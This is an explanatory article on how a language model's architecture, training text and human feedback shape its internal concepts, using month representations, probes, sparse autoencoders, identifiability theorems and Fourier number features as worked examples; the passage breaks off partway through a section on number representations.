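# How architecture, training data and human feedback shape the concepts of a language model

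## What a concept is inside a model, and what could determine it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that track, for example, which month a sentence mentions, whether a number is even, whether a passage expresses anger, and whether the model is about to refuse a request. A concept here is a distinction that the model represents internally and can apply across many inputs.

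Engineers choose the form of the network, called its architecture, and train it on a very large body of text. People then judge the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Any of these could explain why a model has the concepts it has. Finding out which is an empirical problem that is difficult even to state.

### From words to activation vectors

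A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion adjustable numbers (its weights), has a list of roughly 256,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with 2,304 entries in this model. The vectors then pass through 26 layers. In a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small sub-network, the MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the token's vector, so each token has a single vector that the layers update in turn. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token.

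In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) ran "The month of the year is" followed by each month's name through Gemma 2 2B, and kept the vector at the final token after every layer. Each layer gives twelve points in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and claims about how a model represents months are claims about points like these.

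The points depend on context. Older word-embedding methods give each word a single fixed vector, so the vector for "May" also reflects its use as an auxiliary verb and doesn't fit the pattern of the other months. Gemma uses the surrounding words to determine which meaning applies, and its vectors for the months form a more regular pattern as they pass through the layers.

### Present, arranged, used

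A concept is present in a model if the model's activations carry information about it. For example, if the concept of March is present, the activations for "the meeting is in March" and "March was cold that year" have something in common that the activations for the same sentences with "April" lack.

Arrangement is how a representation is positioned relative to others. In several models, the representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Another model could separate the months just as cleanly but give them twelve unrelated directions.

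Use concerns when the representation influences the output. Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from Harding (2023): that a pattern of activations bears information about a property, and that the system uses this information to perform a task. It also argues that success on one task is not enough, since a real representation should help explain behaviour across the tasks where the property matters.

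These distinctions matter because presence, arrangement and use don't always go together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave three models 144 problems of the form "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 and Mistral 7B solved 125. GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, solved 10, slightly fewer than the roughly 12 expected from random guessing among the months. Yet GPT-2 also represents the months in a circle. When the researchers replaced the starting month's position on the circle with another month's in Llama and Mistral, the models' preferences shifted towards the correct answer for the substituted month. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector.

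In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, rather than by moving around the circle like the hand of a clock. Given "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and only then converts 14 to February. When the group copied the relevant part of the activations from the month question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 and never a month. Even on questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activations yielded the correct sum (30, in that case) 63% of the time, so in those cases the model had computed the sum but failed to convert it to the right month.

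The two results are probably compatible. Engels and colleagues intervened on the vector of the starting month, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token of the question, where the addition happens. The model may use the circle to identify the starting month but do the addition with a different representation. Feucht and colleagues limit their claim to one model, so other models may do the addition differently.

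### The stages of training

Before training, engineers choose the architecture, which includes the type of network (a Transformer or an alternative), the number of layers, the width of the vectors and how the parts connect. They also choose a training setup, which includes the tokenizer, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights) and the random seed that sets the starting weights. The setup is separate from the architecture and the data, but it can also affect concepts. For example, a network that receives "September" as two pieces has a different problem to solve from one that receives it whole.

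Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token over a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens, and after each batch the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. This produces a base model. Given the prompt "Which month comes after March?", a base model may answer, or it may continue with more quiz questions, because such questions often appear in lists.

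Everything after pretraining counts as post-training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, but on text that somebody has selected or written for the purpose. In the classic version of preference feedback, a person compares two of the model's answers and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to score answers as the raters would, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Each comparison supplies at most one bit of information, while an example answer in instruction tuning supplies every word. Some developers add a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check,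 such as mathematics problems with known solutions, where the program supplies the reward instead of a rater.

Many studies do not separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference feedback, because a released "chat" or "instruct" model has often gone through both. Comparing such a model with its base model can show that their concepts differ, but not which stage was responsible. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with people on judgements of which objects are most alike. Only a few model families had versions saved after separate stages. In those, both instruction tuning and DPO tended to bring the models' judgements closer to people's, and training on checkable tasks had a smaller effect, but the researchers warn that there were too few saved versions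 for a systematic analysis.

### What "determined by" means

The text determines the arrangement of the months if training on different text, with the same architecture, training setup and feedback, would change the arrangement. This is a claim about models that perhaps nobody has trained. Every model needs some architecture to represent months at all, but if the months still form a circle after every reasonable change of network, architecture does not determine the circle in this sense.

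The claim that a factor such as training text determines a concept is vague without a specific alternative for comparison. Replacing an encyclopedia with newspapers is a different change from deleting every mention of the seasons. The claim also needs a measure of noise, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed won't produce identical models. Finally, it needs a specific outcome, since different factors could determine different properties of a concept. For example, the text could determine how the model's representations of the months are arranged relative to each other, while human feedback determines when the model mentions them.

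To see another difficulty, suppose researchers train two architectures on two bodies of text and score, from 0 to 100, how well each model's representations of the months reproduce calendar order.

| | Ordinary text | Text with few calendar passages |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 90 | 80 |
| Architecture B | 80 | 20 |

Thinning out the calendar passages lowers architecture A's score by 10 points and architecture B's by 60, so the effect of the text depends on the architecture. The 70-point gap between the best cell and the worst can therefore be divided in two ways. If we switch the architecture first and the text second, architecture accounts for 10 points and text for 60. In the other order, architecture accounts for 60 and text for 10. Architecture's share is 14% or 86%, and nothing in the data favours either order. Averaging the two gives 50%, but that is only a convention, and it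 hides the most useful fact in the table, which is that architecture B does much worse when calendar text is scarce.

If the bottom right cell had been 70, both networks would have lost 10 points from the change in text, and a split would have made sense, at least for these two networks and two corpora. Only experiments can show whether real factors add up so neatly. Where they interact, the question "what percentage comes from the data?" has no answer.

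### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a finished model's activations without changing the model. To probe for months of the year, they would collect activation vectors from many sentences, label each with its month, and learn one set of weights per month. Each month's score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and the probe picks the month with the highest score. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not fitted to, the concept is present. With a suitable target, a probe can also test how concepts are arranged. Engels and colleagues fitted one whose two outputs were the month's coordinates on a circle. A probe can't show whether the model uses a concept, because, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out, information that a probe can extract may play no part in what the model does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports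 that networks pick up properties incidentally, and that networks with less capacity seem less prone to this. A difference in probe accuracy between a wide and a narrow network may therefore reflect spare capacity. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe's accuracy also depends on the probe and its data, which matters when comparing two models.

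A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trains one by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where x is the original vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, and c lists how much of each direction is in the sum. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large amounts, which drives most of them to zero. Each direction is a candidate feature, a pattern that responds to one identifiable property of the input. One direction in the paper responded to apostrophes, and subtracting it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s".

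A sparse autoencoder can reveal that a concept is present, and removing a feature tests whether the model uses it. Whether a feature counts as a month feature depends partly on the thresholds chosen. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) required a month feature to be active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. It is harder to find how concepts are arranged, because a circle needs two dimensions and a single feature has one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that an autoencoder can capture a curved arrangement whole, with a compact group of features, or in pieces, with features that each cover one region. Someone who inspects those pieces one at a time could find a feature for the summer months and miss that the months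 form a circle. Training the autoencoder again can also produce a different set of features.

A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once, for example a base model and the chat model made from it. Both models share one list of amounts for a given text, but each dictionary entry has two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the lengths of the two directions on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal lengths give 0.5. If the base model's direction has zero length, the value is 1, and the feature looks like a product of chat training. The paper counts features from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and those at 0.9 or above as chat-only, though some ways of training the crosscoder produce chat-only features that are artefacts. The crosscoder mainly shows whether a feature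 is present in one model or both. A shared feature may still be positioned differently among its neighbours in the chat model, or affect the answers differently.

Steering tests whether a model uses a feature. Researchers add the feature's direction to the activations, multiplied by some strength, and see how the output changes. Feucht and colleagues applied a variant to "four months after March", where the internal sum is 7 (4 + 3). They altered the activations to encode 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Across their tasks, such edits moved probability towards the intended targets. However, they had to amplify the signal tenfold, and they suspect that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but sometimes at a strength that ordinary text would never produce. Removing a feature is a useful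 additional test. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes the general method of removing or altering a property in the activations and measuring the effect on predictions. When Feucht and colleagues silenced 28 units in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 95% to 24%.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory uses the statistics of a text to derive how concepts should be arranged in a model trained on it. Its weakness is that the model in the proof differs from the models people use. Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embeddings. They observed the same shapes in larger models but did not derive them.

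Controlled training runs, in which researchers train models that differ in one ingredient and compare them, come closest to the counterfactual. Training is expensive, so most of these models are small, and a result may not carry over to large ones. Comparisons of finished models can include large systems because they are already trained, but developers change architecture, text and feedback together. Studdiford and colleagues used statistical adjustment to separate the effects of these ingredients and still call their evidence correlational. They could not assess the make-up of the training text because too few developers document it.

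Researchers can also train each of several base models on each of several sets of feedback data, which fills in a table like the invented one above. Each base model combines an architecture with a body of pretraining text, so this comparison can't show which of the two produced a difference between base models. Saved versions of a single model show when a concept appears or shifts during training. This timing is limited evidence of the cause, because a late stage may bring out something that pretraining had already prepared.

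People are a useful comparison for language models because children learn many of the same concepts from far less text, along with bodily experience and correction by adults. But people and models can give the same answers through different internal processes, and researchers cannot repeat a child's upbringing with different language to test its effect.

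## What theory says the text alone determines

If the training text determines how a model arranges the months, someone with only the text should be able to predict the arrangement without training a network. Karkada and colleagues made that prediction for word embeddings, using counts of how often words appear near each other. Other theorists ask what two networks must have in common if they make the same predictions.

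### Deriving the circle of months

Let P_i be the probability of word i in a text, and P_ij the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. Karkada and colleagues count words as nearby if they lie within 16 positions of each other, and they give closer pairs more weight. If two words have nothing to do with each other, P_ij is about P_i × P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*, has one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary, and its entries show how far each pair departs from chance:

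M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

An entry of 0 means that two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and an entry of 1 means that they appear together three times as often as that. All entries lie between −2 and 2.

Word2vec, a standard embedding method, moves the vectors of words that often appear together closer and pushes those of unrelated words apart. Karkada and co-workers showed in 2025 that this comes close to solving a simpler problem, choosing the vectors so that their dot products match M* as closely as possible. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.) The simpler problem has an exact solution, which uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that is only rescaled when the matrix multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Embeddings with d dimensions keep the d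 patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and a word's coordinate along each pattern is its value in the pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue.

To derive a circle from this, Karkada and colleagues assume that the text has translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. The entry for January and February is then the same as the entry for June and July or for December and January.

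Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Suppose the entries are 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. Winter's row of the matrix is 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, and each later row is the one above it shifted by one place. The matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
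| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The pattern with eigenvalue 1.9 gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the seasons' average. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 are the same wave shifted by one season, so the symmetry forces their eigenvalues to be equal. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying by √0.9 puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points are evenly spaced on a circle, in calendar order. The last pattern raises winter and summer by 0.27 along a third axis and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers have seen this saddle in how real language models represent the months.

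The circle comes first when co-occurrence decreases with distance, but symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this. If writers mostly contrasted summer with winter, the entries might be 0.1 for neighbours and 0.4 for opposites. The alternating pattern would then have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the circular pair only 0.6, so the arrangement would mainly separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

For the twelve months of the year, the patterns are waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles per year. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. From this, the theory predicts that a wave with n cycles has an amplitude close to √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so the once-a-year wave, which produces the circle, is always the largest.

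### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed the predicted closed loop, apart from "May", which the researchers left out when finding the main directions because the word has another meaning. The theory predicts an open curve for historical years, since they don't repeat in a cycle. The embeddings followed this curve, with kinks around the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles on the wars that those years break the symmetry. The geometry therefore reflects the text's coverage as well as its regularities.

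The theory predicted the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes. The group attributes this mismatch to a simplifying assumption that M* has no negative eigenvalues. On Wikipedia, M* has roughly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

The group computed the embeddings directly from M* instead of running word2vec, so this test shows only that real text has nearly the assumed symmetry. The evidence that trained networks follow the same statistics is a mainly visual comparison with Gemma 2 2B. The model's representations of months and years have the predicted shapes. So do those of US states, whose main patterns vary slowly across the map, but only after the group set aside the largest pattern. That pattern separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, which reflects the tokenizer rather than geography.

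Karkada and colleagues suggest that principles independent of architecture largely govern such shapes. Their evidence is thin, since the two larger models they examined, Gemma 2 2B and a text-embedding model derived from Gemma 3, are both Transformers from one developer.

### Why the circle survives deletion

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention two months. They describe the test as removing all such sentences, but they edited the matrix instead, setting every entry between two months to 0, the value for words that meet only by chance, and leaving the rest alone. Deleting the sentences would have made the months appear together less often than chance predicts, and would also have removed the other words in those sentences. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order,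 and the dot products between them came close to the erased values.

The information survives in other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many observed ones. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has its own peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

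P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on either side. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their peaks, so the symmetry now holds across a large part of the vocabulary and not just for the months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit changes only the 144 entries in the months' own block. With enough seasonal words, such a small change barely affects the leading eigenvectors.

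Two smaller tests support this explanation. Ten strongly seasonal words, together with the edited months, were enough to restore the calendar order, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not enough.

The result also depends on the embedding having a limited number of dimensions. An embedding with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words could reproduce the edited matrix in full, including the gap left by the edit. A narrower one has to compress the matrix, and it keeps the large patterns that many words share. In this theory, the text determines the circle through thousands of passages about snow, harvests and school holidays, most of which mention no more than one month. Nobody in this study trained a language model on the altered statistics, so the result shows robustness only for word embeddings.

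### Other shapes from other symmetries

A calendar allows one kind of move, shifting every month by the same number of places. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation to any group, a set of moves that can be combined and undone. If a family of words has the same co-occurrence statistics after every move in the group, the group determines which patterns are possible in the embeddings. The text determines the size of each pattern, and therefore their order.

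For the months, the extended theory recovers the circle, and Storan and colleagues measured the fit. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, calendar distance explained 87% of the variation in the months' entries. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.35 for shuffled month labels.

Musical chords have a richer symmetry. Transposition shifts all the notes of a chord by the same interval, and inversion mirrors them, turning major chords into minor ones. In 371 chorales by Bach, this symmetry explained 82% of the variation in which of the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other, using 19 free values instead of 300. The theory then predicts two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords, each in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. Predicted and actual positions had a similarity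 of 0.98. This agreement is nearly automatic once the statistics have the symmetry, because Storan and colleagues also compute their embeddings directly from the matrix. ChordBERT, a small Transformer trained on chord sequences, provides a better test. Its activations contain the same rings, with a similarity of 0.91, though the group estimated the sizes of the patterns from the activations themselves.

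They also re-examined a finding by Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) that large language models place stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts a sphere in three dimensions, followed in further dimensions by finer patterns called spherical harmonics. Five of the seven models had these patterns in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the similarity between the spherical part and the true positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 by chance.

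In the Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky, because names such as "Phoenix" and "Cancer" mostly appear there in other senses. There was a relation in four star-observing guides totalling only 131,000 words, and embeddings made from them matched the sky at 0.55, against 0.22 by chance. But Storan and colleagues chose these guides from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics tracked the sky. These guides are evidence that text suitable for learning the sphere exists, but they don't establish whether the models learned it from such text.

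The theory covers only families of words with a symmetry, and the authors note that many families have none. Anger and refusal, for example, have no obvious equivalent of a one-month shift. Numbers do have periodic representations, but the causes are harder to separate. Because the theory works from pair counts, it explains how a model might arrange the months but not what the model does with them.

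### When two models make the same predictions

A different kind of theorem makes no assumption about symmetry, or about which words are nearby. It concerns any model that predicts the next token y from a text x by the rule

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Here f(x) is the final vector that the network computes for the text x, and g(y) is the learned output vector for token y. The symbol ∝ means the model rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Most current language models have this form.

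Outputs can't determine f and g completely. Take any invertible matrix A, replace f(x) with A f(x), and replace g(y) with A⁻ᵀ g(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The dot product becomes

(A f(x))·(A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g(y) = f(x)·g(y),

so every prediction stays the same. For example, let f(x) = (3, 1) and g(y) = (1, 2), with a dot product of 5. Doubling the first entry of f and halving the first entry of g gives (6, 1) and (0.5, 2), and the dot product is still 5. A whole family of models with different internal vectors is therefore indistinguishable from outside.

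Roeder and others proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, this is the only freedom. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025). If two models give every token the same probability after every text, a single invertible matrix turns the final vectors of one into those of the other. Both models must have the same vocabulary and final vectors of the same length, M. At least one must also meet a diversity condition, which requires its text vectors to span all M dimensions and the differences between its output vectors to do the same. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it has more than enough output vectors to meet the condition.

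The proof is short. Equal probabilities mean equal ratios of probabilities, so for any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Diversity lets us choose M tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. These differences form the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences for the same tokens form the columns of L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L is invertible, f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x), and the matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the same for every text.

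This argument does not depend on how the network computes f. A Transformer and an LSTM that made identical predictions would have equivalent final vectors, even if the rest of their computation differed. If both predicted the text's distribution perfectly, the text would determine those vectors up to the choice of A.

An invertible matrix can stretch the circle of months into an ellipse, but it can't merge two months or change their order around the loop. A linear probe that works on one model also has an exact counterpart for the other. The same freedom exists in versions of word2vec that give each word a second vector for its role as context. Karkada and colleagues removed it by assuming a particular relationship between the starting values of the two sets of vectors. In such a model, the text determines that the months form a loop in calendar order, but the roundness of the loop depends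 partly on the starting weights.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the conditions on dimension and diversity. Two models with identical predictions then need to agree, up to a linear map, only in the parts of their vectors that affect the predictions. The rest can differ in any way. So if one model represents the step from "easy" to "easiest" as parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", a model with the same predictions must do so in the subspace that affects those predictions, but perhaps not in the full space.

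Trained models don't meet the premise of identical predictions. Developers fix the number of dimensions, which limits the distributions a model can express. The exponential also gives every string some probability, but many of those strings never appear in real text, so no model of this form can match the distribution of real text exactly. The practical question is what happens when two models only approximate it.

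### Nearly equal predictions

The usual measure of closeness between two predictions, p and p′, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) over tokens drawn from p. It is zero only when the predictions are identical. Pretraining reduces the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's, because the model's loss equals the lowest possible loss plus this divergence.

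Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee that their representations are similar. Their construction can be illustrated with the months. In the first model, the output vectors of the months are spaced around a circle in calendar order, and texts whose most likely next word is April are represented in April's direction. The second model has the months in a shuffled order, and each month's texts move with it. Both models still rank April first for the same texts, but the next most likely months differ. April's neighbours are March and May in the first model, and could be August and December in the second. If all the output vectors are made longer, the top month takes almost all of the probability in both models, so the KL divergence falls towards zero even though the two arrangements stay as different as before.

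In a simulation of this kind, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But a similarity score that equals 1 when a linear map links two sets of vectors stayed at or below 0.001.

The construction proves that such pairs exist, but training might never produce them. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same image classifier twice, using final vectors with only two entries. The vectors for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one run, and between those for cars and horses in the other. The two runs had nearly the same loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a similarity score of 0.55. But their KL divergence was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example illustrates the shuffling without confirming the theorem's extreme case. Ten classes in two dimensions also leave little room for a stable layout.

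In a follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) look for a measure of closeness between models that does carry over to their representations. They compare the models' logits, the raw scores f(x)·g(y) before the exponential. Suppose two models both give April a probability of 0.99998, but one gives March 0.000019 and August 0.000001, and the other swaps those two values. The KL divergence is only about 0.00005, but the logits of March and of August each differ by about 2.9. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if the logits are close enough on average, some linear map approximately turns one model's final vectors into the other's.

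A small KL divergence does limit the difference in logits if every token's probability stays above some minimum τ. The squared logit distance is then at most (4 log²τ / τ) times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. To guarantee a squared distance below 1 with this bound, the KL divergence would have to be under about 0.00000004. The authors conclude that the bound gives no useful control in practice.

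They also trained small "student" networks to copy a larger network's predictions on images. Students trained to match the larger network's logits kept more of its linearly readable concepts than students trained to minimise the KL divergence. Pretraining uses a KL-type objective, so two language models with almost the same loss could arrange their concepts differently, especially where the differences involve tokens to which both assign very low probability. This is less likely for the months, because all twelve are plausible after a phrase like "the meeting is in", so their relative probabilities affect the loss. How far this holds across a whole vocabulary is an empirical question.

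### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis is broader than the two lines of theory above, which concern particular kinds of model. It proposes that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which part of this follows mathematically.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. The observations could be the two halves of a letter. A latent variable satisfies mediation if the halves are independent once we know its value, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. It satisfies redundancy if we can work out its value from either half alone. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Their standard example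 is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where the observations are two distant chunks of the gas. We can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us no information about the other.

Their central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Intuitively, each half of the letter reveals the redundant variable, so the halves share it, and everything they share passes through the mediating variable. If each half makes the month clear, then a reader whose latent variables explain all the connections between the halves must have the information about the month, whatever form those variables take.

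Suppose Alice's variable satisfies mediation. By a second theorem, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variable, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if it is a natural latent. To see why the "only if" part holds, suppose Bob uses one half of the letter as his latent variable. He can use either half, because the two halves are independent once we know one of them. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each half, which is the redundancy condition.

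Both theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy. But a natural latent doesn't always exist, even approximately. For example, the month a letter was written usually wouldn't be a natural latent for the letter's two halves, because they also share an author, a place and a subject, which the month doesn't account for. Exact natural latents exist only when some quantity can be computed from each observation separately and the observations are independent given that quantity.

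The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent variable contains the information about the month, but not that a simple probe could read it, that the months lie in a circle, or that Bob uses them. For example, if his latent variable is a verbatim copy of half the letter, it determines the month in the theorem's sense, though he may have no separate representation of months. The theorems also don't model training, so they don't show that training a network on next-token prediction produces variables that satisfy mediation. And they assume that both agents make the same predictions and divide the world into observations in the same way.

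Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that convergence is common. Infants learn words from a few examples, and different networks seem to develop similar representations, an observation behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Natural latents could explain this, but so could shared architecture or overlapping training data, and the theorems don't establish which does.

### What remains for the architecture

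The theorems about equal predictions cover only the final vectors, and Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. The theorems therefore don't cover the circle that Engels and colleagues altered or the units that Feucht and colleagues silenced, which lie inside the network. Two models could reach equivalent final vectors through different intermediate concepts. For example, one might add month numbers while the other rotates around a circle. Karkada and colleagues also have no theory of how a Transformer uses context to separate the month of May from the verb over successive layers.

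How long a model trains can also affect which concepts it learns. The embedding theory describes the best solution for a given M*, but real training stops before reaching it. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones. A concept that depends on complicated correlations may therefore be missing from a model that trained briefly or whose architecture learns them slowly, even if the text contains everything needed to learn it.

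Width has a more direct effect. The text determines each pattern's eigenvalue, and the number of dimensions determines how many patterns fit, starting with the largest eigenvalue. In the four-season example, three dimensions hold the constant pattern and the full circle. Two dimensions hold the constant pattern and only one direction of the circle, so the seasons fall on a line. If that direction runs from winter to summer, spring and autumn land on the same point, and the model loses the distinction between them. Among networks wide enough to learn the same task, width may also affect how consistent the result is. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, about 20 networks at each width, and found that wider networks had more similar representations across random seeds.

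## Tracing one concept to its causes: how models represent numbers

Integers have exact properties that researchers can look for inside a model. For example, 47 is odd and leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, varying the training text, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer separately to find out which of these lead a model to represent such remainders.

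### Waves in number embeddings

A token's embedding is the vector that the model looks up for it before the first layer. If we list the values of one entry of the embedding for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, a Fourier transform splits the list into waves with different periods. An entry that is high for even numbers and low for odd ones gives a wave of period 2. An entry that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can contain waves of periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Adding up the strength of each wave over all the entries gives a spectrum.

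Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of GPT-2-XL, an older Transformer with 1.5 billion weights. The two studies share four authors. To test whether the model uses such waves, they trained it further on sums such as 15 + 93, after which it got 99.7% of new sums right. Removing the short waves from the output of the attention steps lowered accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing the long waves from the output of the MLPs lowered it to 36%, with answers off by 10, 50 or 100 but correct in the last digit. The model uses the long waves to get the rough size of the answer and the short ones to pick out the exact number.

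These waves came from pretraining. The same network, trained from random weights on only the addition problems, had no spikes and reached 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights, reached only 54% when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained embeddings, kept them fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

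### Spikes and remainder classes

Spikes alone are weak evidence that a model has learned anything about numbers. Fu and colleagues found them at periods 2, 5 and 10 in nine released language models, including several that aren't Transformers, and in the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same spikes appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people favour round numbers, which raises the counts at multiples of 5 and 10.

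The second measurement is a linear probe that reads n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n. Fu and colleagues score it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

κ is a percentage here, with 0 for chance accuracy and 100 for perfect accuracy. At T = 10, for example, a probe that gets 82% of the numbers right has a κ of 80.

The controlled comparison uses four models, each with roughly 300 million weights and trained on about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The tokenizer gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. One model is a Transformer. Two others, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, are recent designs that read text in order and update a running summary by a linear rule. The fourth is an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network.

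The Transformer's κ is 96 at T = 2 and 85 at T = 10, and Gated DeltaNet's values are 95 and 78. The LSTM stays near chance for every T, even though its spike at period 10 is larger than the Transformer's.

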